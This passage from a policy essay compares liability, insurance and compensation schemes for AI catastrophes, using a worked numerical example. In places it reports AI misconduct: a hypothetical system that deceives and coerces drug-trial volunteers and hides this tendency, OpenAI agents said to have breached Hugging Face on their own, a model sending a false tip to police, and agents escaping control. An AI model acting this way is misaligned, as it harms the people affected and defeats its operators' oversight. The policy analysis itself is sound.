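in total. Four developers that each gave $1 million would secure $16 million for a project, $12 million of it from the government. One developer that gave $4 million would secure only $4 million. The formula favours research that many companies find useful, though a company that could pass itself off as four would collect the extra $12 million as well.

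The fee would work as a tax on dangerous training runs, and taxpayers would still have to pay the victims. This makes little difference for the very worst outcomes because, as Trout notes, a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of an immense catastrophe when their systems cause smaller accidents, because nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe itself. Developers would pay through punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the harm.

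In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that cannot find enough volunteers for a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The harm is limited, but the case shows that the system will deceive and coerce people against its developer's wishes. A more capable system might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more damage. The developer would therefore compensate the injured participants and pay an additional sum reflecting the larger risk it took.

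In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of a system that has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. The expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and 8,000 from the second. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the expected harm is $81 billion. If the developer could expect 20 near misses, each would have to cost it about $4 billion.

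The method works only if the developer can pay the punitive damages. In Weil's illustration, the limit depends on the number of near misses for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest award that a developer and its insurer could pay, or $10 trillion if they could pay $10 billion. If there are only 10, the limit falls to 10 times that award, or $100 billion.

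The method fails for the most dangerous systems. If the chance of extinction in the example were 1% instead of 0.0001%, damages for each of the 20 near misses would have to be about $40 trillion. No developer could pay that, so developers would be charged for only a tiny part of the risk from these systems. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need another approach, such as approving models before release, as they do with drugs.

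One of Trout's four objections to this plan is legal. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed ordinary damages. Weil agrees that the law would have to change, and would like legislators to announce the new rule before the first case. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be acceptable, so an accident that did $5 million in harm might support a punitive award of about $45 million, far less than $4 billion.

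Trout also doubts that courts could find enough accidents that indicate a larger danger. A developer might even learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without fixing the underlying problem. In an online discussion, Weil takes this concern seriously and wants the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. That would help if courts could recognise such accidents, but they would need to understand why a system failed, which even its developer may not know.

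His third objection is that juries would estimate the risks inconsistently and with too little information. Weil replies that juries need not be accurate in each case as long as they are not biased on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This is right for awards that a developer can afford, but when some awards exceed what it can pay, overestimates no longer cancel out underestimates. Suppose the correct award is $4 billion, the developer has $4 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $1 billion or $7 billion. The developer will pay either $1 billion or $4 billion, an average of only $2.5 billion.

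Finally, Trout thinks that developers facing lawsuits would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research, whereas they could see in advance from a fee which risks to reduce. Weil defends lawsuits on the grounds that neither the government nor the developers yet know which precautions would make these systems safe. Liability leaves the developers to find out, and gives them a reason to delay a model if they can't. The same uncertainty makes Trout's fee hard to set, although his survey would draw on more people's judgment than a jury trial.

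The two also disagree about caps on liability. Weil thinks the nuclear industry's cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate people. Liability does not have to make reactors safe because regulators know how to do that, but he thinks no set of rules could make frontier AI safe. He does support compulsory insurance, and would put part of the punitive damages into a safety fund. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends a similar combination of strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses and wider use of punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

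### Layers of insurance with the state behind them

Weil and Trout both contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which notes their disagreement over punitive damages without settling it. For catastrophes, the report sketches several layers of cover. Ordinary insurers would pay first, then a mutual, which is an insurer owned by the developers. The government would cover losses beyond what private money could cover.

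Investors could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds. They would receive high interest, but would lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster occurred. The money is held in a trust from the start, so it is certain to be available. That certainty is expensive, and the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. Investors would also know far less about the risk than developers do.

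A mutual would give developers a reason to inspect one another and share the cost of safety research, but it might be a less reliable source of money. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster could make investors suddenly pull out of the whole industry. If five developers had each promised to pay $20 billion after an accident at any one of them, and two then failed, $40 billion of the $100 billion would be missing when victims needed it. Reactor owners are less exposed because people would still need their electricity. Developers could reduce the problem by paying into the mutual in advance.

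The government's promise would protect the economy as well as the victims. The report estimates that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew and businesses stopped using AI. This estimate is based on a loose analogy with scenarios for large cyberattacks, and whether businesses would react the same way is a guess. Promising the money beforehand would also let the government ask for things like better security, more disclosure and regular contributions in return. The government could tell insurers how models had scored in classified tests, such as tests of whether they could help someone build a biological weapon.

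### The terrorism insurance programme

The United States has had a backstop of this kind for terrorism since 2002. After September 11, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Many lenders would not finance a building without terrorism cover, so large construction projects stopped. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer the cover and the government to share their losses from a major attack.

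Under rules that took effect in 2020, each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of insurance. The government pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. It later recovers money through surcharges on commercial insurance policies nationwide. For all but the largest attacks, it must collect 140% of what it paid.

If an attack caused $10 billion in insured losses and the insurers' initial shares came to $2 billion, the government would pay $6.4 billion of the remaining $8 billion. It would then collect $8.96 billion in surcharges. After the largest attacks, it would have to recover only part of its payments, or none, but could choose to recover more. The programme has apparently never paid for an attack.

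Unlike the September 11th fund, this programme does not require victims to waive their claims. The government pays insurers, who pay their customers, and an injured person can still sue a building's owner for poor security. A government can therefore keep an industry insurable without such a waiver, although people with no insurance and nobody to sue receive nothing from the programme.

The terrorism insurance programme is a flawed model for AI safety because insurers pay nothing for the government's promise before an attack, and the surcharges fall on careful and careless businesses alike. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. An AI version could limit the surcharges to frontier developers and charge more to those with worse safety ratings. It would also need a new definition of the disasters it covered, because the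 existing programme applies only if the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism. That might include an attack planned with a chatbot's help, but not an accident involving an escaped AI agent.

### Payment without fault

In a report published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2025, Haykel proposes no-fault compensation so that victims would not have to prove which company in a long chain was at fault. They would only have to show that they had suffered a type of harm on the fund's list, and the fund would pay according to a schedule. Haykel focuses mainly on industry-financed funds and suggests starting with a narrow type of harm, such as unauthorised payments by AI agents.

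That suggestion suits the incidents in the report, one of which involved an agent that spent $31 on eggs without permission. A catastrophe fund would be harder to plan because, without past losses, its managers could not tell how much to collect. If membership were voluntary, the fund might also lose its safest members. Suppose three developers have expected losses of $10 million, $50 million and $90 million a year, and each pays the average, $50 million. The safest developer leaves, the average for the other two rises to $70 million, and the one with expected losses of $50 million then has a reason to leave too. Compulsory membership would solve this, but developers would still have less reason to be careful if they all paid the same amount.

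Haykel therefore considers funds that leave some liability in place. In one version, people with serious injuries could still sue, as under no-fault car insurance. In another, the fund would pay victims at once and then recover the money from the company responsible, as the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund does. The car insurance rule is mainly meant to keep minor cases out of court, which would be of little use in a catastrophe because nearly every death would count as serious. Paying first and recovering later fits a catastrophe much better, because victims would not have to wait for a verdict and the developer would still pay, up to the limit of its assets.

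Tran thinks no-fault payment is a reasonable response to technology whose failures are hard to trace, but is much more doubtful that governments should finance it. Companies build AI mostly for profit, and its public benefit is less clear than that of a pandemic vaccine. If taxpayers covered the losses, companies would still keep the gains and might take more risks. Tran finds the case for public money stronger where the government helps create the risk, for instance by deploying the system or developing it in a partnership.

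This is a good argument against a permanent public subsidy, but it does not show that a government should refuse to pay. The victims did not choose the developer's business model, and a government could pay them and then recover the money from the industry. Tran also suggests that a slow response to an AI incident might do less harm than a slow response to a pandemic or financial crisis. That may be true of many incidents, but not of one that left thousands of families without an income.

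An American fund might also leave out victims in other countries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies ran no-fault schemes for vaccine injuries in countries whose courts or insurers could not have helped. Europe's main nuclear liability treaty combines at least €700 million from the operator's insurance with €500 million from the country hosting the plant and €300 million from the member states jointly. Tran presents such layers as a possible model for AI but proposes no specific design. The €1.5 billion total is very small for a catastrophe, and countries without AI companies might see little reason to contribute.

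### Who would pay, and what victims would keep

These proposals would mostly reduce victims' rights through a cap, a limit on whom they could sue, or immunity for developers that join a fund. These losses are less visible than the September 11th waiver, which none of the proposals copies.

| Proposal | Who would finance it | What victims would give up | Safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Claims above the cap and against anyone but the developer | Whatever the insurers demand |
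| Government indemnity with a fee | Taxpayers for losses, while developers' fees pay for research | Claims against anyone but the developer | Taking part in the risk survey |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Developers and their insurers | Nothing | None in particular |
| Layered insurance with a backstop | Insurers, developers, investors, then taxpayers | Not settled | Possibly security and disclosure rules |
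| Terrorism-style backstop | Insurers and taxpayers, then policyholders | Nothing in return for payment | None |
| No-fault fund | Mostly the industry | Nothing or all claims, depending on the version | Audits, if developers receive immunity |

Haykel raises the possibility of immunity for developers that pass an audit and join a no-fault fund. Victims would then depend entirely on the fund's compensation schedule and solvency. Immunity would also weaken the private inspection on which several of the other schemes rely, because insurers have a reason to check a developer's safety only if they might have to pay claims, and immunity would abolish those claims. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to California's advisers on AI policy, who had suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs of their risks.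 Haykel also describes a narrower shield that would protect a developer only against its own customers, who chose to use the system and could negotiate over the risk. Bystanders, who would probably be most of the victims of a catastrophe, could still sue.

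## One AI catastrophe under six compensation rules

Suppose terrorists use an AI model to plan and carry out an attack that kills 5,000 people and destroys $20 billion of property. Every number in this example is invented. The average death claim is worth $2 million, so death claims total $10 billion and all losses total $30 billion. The model's developer can pay at most $25 billion, including $1 billion from liability insurance. The claims against the developer have a 50% chance of success, and they succeed or fail together because they all depend on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

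A legislature could respond with any of these rules:

- **Lawsuits only.** Victims sue the developer, and there is no fund.
- **Waiver fund.** The government offers each bereaved family the full value of its claim in return for a waiver. Families with 95% of the death claims accept. The fund does not pay for property.
- **Waiver fund with a cap.** The same fund operates, but the law also limits the developer's liability to its insurance, as Congress did for the airlines in 2001.
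- **Subrogation fund.** The fund pays the same families, but the government takes over their claims and sues the developer, with no cap.
- **Industry pool.** The developer is strictly liable for up to $25 billion, and victims can prove that its model caused the harm. Its insurer pays the first $1 billion. The developer and five competitors then pay up to $4 billion each.
- **Repayment fund.** Taxpayers finance a fund that pays for all the damage. It recovers $5 billion from the developer if a regulator finds that the company acted imprudently, which has an even chance.

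The table uses the formula for a firm's expected payment to show what the firm would pay under each rule, on average, and who would bear the rest of the $30 billion.

| Rule | Calculation | Developer and its insurer | Other developers | Taxpayers | Victims and their own insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | 0.5 × $25 billion | $12.5 billion | 0 | 0 | $17.5 billion |
| Waiver fund | 0.5 × $20.5 billion | $10.25 billion | 0 | $9.5 billion | $10.25 billion |
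| Waiver fund with a cap | 0.5 × $1 billion | $0.5 billion | 0 | $9.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Subrogation fund | 0.5 × $25 billion | $12.5 billion | 0 | $5.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Industry pool | $1 billion + $4 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion | 0 | $5 billion |
| Repayment fund | 0.5 × $5 billion | $2.5 billion | 0 | $27.5 billion | 0 |

The waivers end $9.5 billion of claims but save the developer and its insurer only $2.25 billion. The developer could never have paid the last $5 billion of the damage, and the other $4.5 billion of waived claims had an even chance of failing anyway. The cap saves them a further $9.75 billion, almost entirely at the expense of property owners. The developer then pays nothing, because its insurer covers the remaining $1 billion.

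Subrogation restores the developer's full expected payment, but it makes the government compete with the remaining victims. If the claims succeed, only $25 billion is available to pay $30 billion of claims, so the government and the remaining victims each collect about 83% of what they are owed. Under the waiver fund, those victims would have collected in full. The government could prevent their shortfall by collecting only after they had been paid, but this would raise taxpayers' average cost from $5.5 billion to $7.25 billion.

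### The same attack without property damage

If the attack destroys no property, the total damage is $10 billion and the developer can pay all of it. Its expected payment, including its insurer's share, is $5 billion with lawsuits only and $0.25 billion with the waiver fund. The waivers reduce the expected payment by 95%, compared with 18% in the original case. Adding the cap would not reduce it further, because the remaining claims total only $0.5 billion, which is below the cap.

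A waiver therefore protects a developer most when deaths and injuries make up most of the damage and the developer could have paid for them. A biological attack might meet both conditions. A fund for the bereaved would protect the developer very little after a cyberattack that mainly shut down factories and power stations, unless the legislature also capped the developer's liability.

### What a precaution is worth

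Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of the original attack from 1% to 0.5% without changing the odds in court. It would prevent an average of $150 million of damage a year. The developer and its insurer would save $62.5 million a year with lawsuits only or the subrogation fund, $51 million with the waiver fund, $25 million with the industry pool, $12.5 million with the repayment fund and $2.5 million with the cap. The pool would also save the five competitors a total of $100 million a year, so they would have a strong reason to press for the precaution.

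In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that a shortage of assets is the main reason AI companies take too little care. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share matters more. He cites an economic model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that may fail for lack of profit spends less on care, while a firm whose main danger is a large liability claim may spend more than is efficient.

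A guess about two executives is weak evidence, but the model shows a limit of the calculation. A developer that expects to go out of business if it falls behind may skip the precaution under all six rules.

### Establishing which model was involved

Every rule except suing the terrorists themselves requires some knowledge of whose model they used. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how investigators might find out. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and said an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model powered the agent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had also gone to the police.

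OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigation had found. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly claimed responsibility on July 21 and later published a technical report that identified the two models involved.

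Attribution required the victim's records, the developer's records, a detail that appeared in both, and a developer willing to admit the match. Families suing after the hypothetical attack might have none of the last three.

Finding out why a model acted as it did takes even more access. Two employees of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that OpenAI could redact the findings. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report indicates otherwise. For a thorough investigation, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,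 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October that asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse the causes of incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report could be as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety engineer. Trout and colleagues warn that fear of liability leads companies to hide what their investigators find. A fund could counter this by limiting a developer's liability only if its records are complete, and by presuming that its model contributed to the disaster if it destroyed or failed to keep its logs. Developers would need to keep their logs for a long time, because they may not detect an incident until long after it happens. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police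 in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September.

### When several models may have contributed

Suppose the terrorists might have used models from three developers, and a court finds a 40% chance that the first developer's model made the attack possible, 35% for the second and 25% for the third. None of the three would be liable under the traditional test of causation, which requires a probability above 50%. The waiver fund would still pay most of the bereaved, but lawsuits, subrogation and repayment would recover nothing. The industry pool would work better if all three developers were members and the law required proof only that some member's model was responsible.

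Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that responsibility for an AI system's behaviour can be traced through human choices: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions and the supervision afterwards. He proposes a rule borrowed from the American law on cleaning up contaminated sites, under which each contributor would owe a share and have the burden of proving that it should be smaller. In the example, the three developers would owe $12 billion, $10.5 billion and $7.5 billion. If each could pay up to $25 billion, the victims would recover the full $30 billion, but they would be left $5 billion short if only one developer were liable.

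Setting the shares is difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Hilbert would therefore also presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and leave the company to prove that it had taken adequate care. That would help victims who lack access to evidence, but not if the evidence did not exist.

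### Terrorists with no money

The older industrial schemes mostly dealt with accidents, but this case involves a deliberate attack. A court might assign 60% of the responsibility to the terrorists and 40% to the developer. If each owed only its own share, the developer would owe $12 billion and the victims could never collect the other $18 billion. If the claims had an even chance of success, the developer's expected payment under lawsuits or subrogation would fall from $12.5 billion to $6 billion.

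Hilbert notes that the law can instead make each wrongdoer liable for the entire harm when it cannot be divided among them. The developer's expected payment would then return to $12.5 billion. This is harsh on a company whose safeguards were only slightly deficient, so a legislature might prefer that a fund pay the terrorists' share. Under Hilbert's framework, a user who gets around reasonable safeguards bears more of the responsibility, but companies remain liable if their safeguards were inadequate.

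A fund's definition of a disaster could exclude the attack. The federal guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that actions directed by an attacker do not count as the primary cause of such an incident, so a fund that used this definition would pay nothing for this attack. The definition in Anthropic's draft bill would be a better starting point because it includes biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as models that escape control.

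### Models that anyone can download

If a developer has released a model's weights, the terrorists can run the model on their own computers, leaving the developer with no logs, and can remove its safeguards. Hilbert thinks such changes should shift liability from the developer to whoever made or used the altered version, but those people may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The industry pool has a similar problem if the model came from a university or a foreign company that never joined it.

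The EU's new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but they apply when a company distributes a model as part of a commercial offering or builds it into a paid product (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). The paper favours making commercial distributors liable for foreseeable harm from inadequate safeguards. These distributors include cloud providers, hosting platforms and companies that fine-tune models for customers, and they are easier to find than the terrorists and more likely to have money.

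Liability of that kind would not reach a copy that the terrorists had downloaded free from a private website. A fund could cover such attacks only if it paid victims regardless of the model's origin. A levy on commercial developers and hosts could finance it, but those companies could fairly object that they were paying for harm done with someone else's model. Heavy liability might also discourage useful releases. Hilbert points out that open models can help when closed ones refuse on safety grounds, and a policy paper by Wong for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, proposes stronger protection from liability for developers of lower-risk open models.

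### Victims in other countries

Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 dead lived abroad and the waiver fund paid only for residents. Its waivers would end $5.7 billion of claims instead of $9.5 billion. If the foreign families could sue in the United States, the developer's expected payment would be $12.15 billion, and the fund would save it only $0.35 billion. If American courts sent their cases abroad, as they did with the Bhopal victims' cases, the foreign families might receive nothing. A legislature that wanted to protect the developer would therefore have a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to include foreign victims.

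National laws are not automatically coordinated. Tran recalls that Europe's main nuclear liability treaty and a United Nations treaty operated independently until the late 1980s, so a country that belonged to one had no automatic claim for an accident in a country that belonged to the other. AI supply chains make this problem worse. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The local company is the more obvious defendant, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

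An international fund could pay victims directly, as the vaccine injury schemes did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and let the victims' governments claim against the developer. Financing the fund would be hard. If every member country had to contribute as much as the European nuclear treaty requires, poorer countries could not join, although their citizens might have the least chance of compensation at home.

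### A pool with only six members

The American nuclear pool collects from the owners of 95 reactors, so no owner pays more than about $166 million per reactor for one accident. Six AI developers would each have to pay $4 billion to raise $24 billion, so if one could not pay, the victims could receive up to $4 billion less. If two of the five competitors could pay only $1 billion each, the pool would collect $6 billion less, and the victims' unpaid losses would rise from $5 billion to $11 billion.

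*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers which companies could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability, which Trout takes as roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Using mid-2025 figures, he judged that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, and that many start-ups could not. He thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's survival depended on whether investors would provide more money after a disaster. Both companies' finances have changed greatly since then, but a pool's members would still need to be able to pay when investors are frightened.

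Trout and colleagues mention an alternative, residual liability, under which the rest of the industry pays only what the responsible company cannot. In the invented case, the developer would pay its full $25 billion if the claims succeeded, and the five competitors would pay $1 billion each. A legislature could combine this with the subrogation fund:

| | Claims succeed | Claims fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
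| Developer and its insurer | $25 billion | 0 | $12.5 billion |
| Other developers | $5 billion | 0 | $2.5 billion |
| Taxpayers | 0 | $9.5 billion | $4.75 billion |
| Victims and their own insurers | 0 | $20.5 billion | $10.25 billion |

This combination costs the competitors much less than the industry pool and keeps the developer's expected payment at $12.5 billion. Bereaved families who join the fund are paid whatever the court decides. Property owners still get nothing if the claims fail, so the legislature would have to choose between strict liability, a larger fund, and leaving owners to rely on their own insurance. The arrangement would also ruin the developer if the claims succeeded. It would work only if the government used its right to sue, which American governments have seldom done.

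### Losses that no state could cover

Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone. If an engineered virus did as much damage, the industry pool's $25 billion would cover about 0.25% of the losses. American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, according to Trout's 2025 paper, but that money also has to back their other policies.

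The repayment fund fails first because it promises to cover every loss. If the virus killed a million people, paying $2 million for each death would cost $2 trillion before the fund paid anything for injuries or lost business. A flat payment of $100,000 for each death would cost $100 billion, which a rich government could probably borrow. A fund could therefore set lower payments in advance for the largest disasters and put deaths and serious injuries ahead of property. But lower payments make it harder to justify asking families to waive their claims in return.

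Tran suggests that governments may need to share the losses from the worst AI disasters, since these could exceed what any one country can pay. But a pandemic would damage all their budgets at once, so an international pool would spread its cost much less effectively than the cost of a nuclear accident in one country.

### Disasters that leave nobody to compensate

Every compensation rule fails if an AI system wipes out humanity, because nobody remains to bring a claim or pay one. The developer's expected payment for such a disaster is therefore zero under all six rules, however careless it was. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors for investors in its share prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

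Trout (2025) argues that insurance could still help indirectly, because precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce extinction risk to the extent that the two have common causes. Other proposals would influence developers more directly by charging them before a disaster, while they still have money to lose, through either a fee on dangerous training runs or Weil's punitive damages for near misses.

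Punitive damages would require courts to learn about near misses, which the new federal guidance asks developers to report voluntarily. The proposal conflicts with that guidance because a company that expected to pay billions for admitting that its model had nearly escaped would have a strong reason to keep quiet. A legislature could make reporting compulsory and set the penalty for concealment higher than the damages a company would avoid by hiding the event. It could also reduce the damages for companies that report promptly, though too large a reduction would mean they no longer paid for the risk they had taken.
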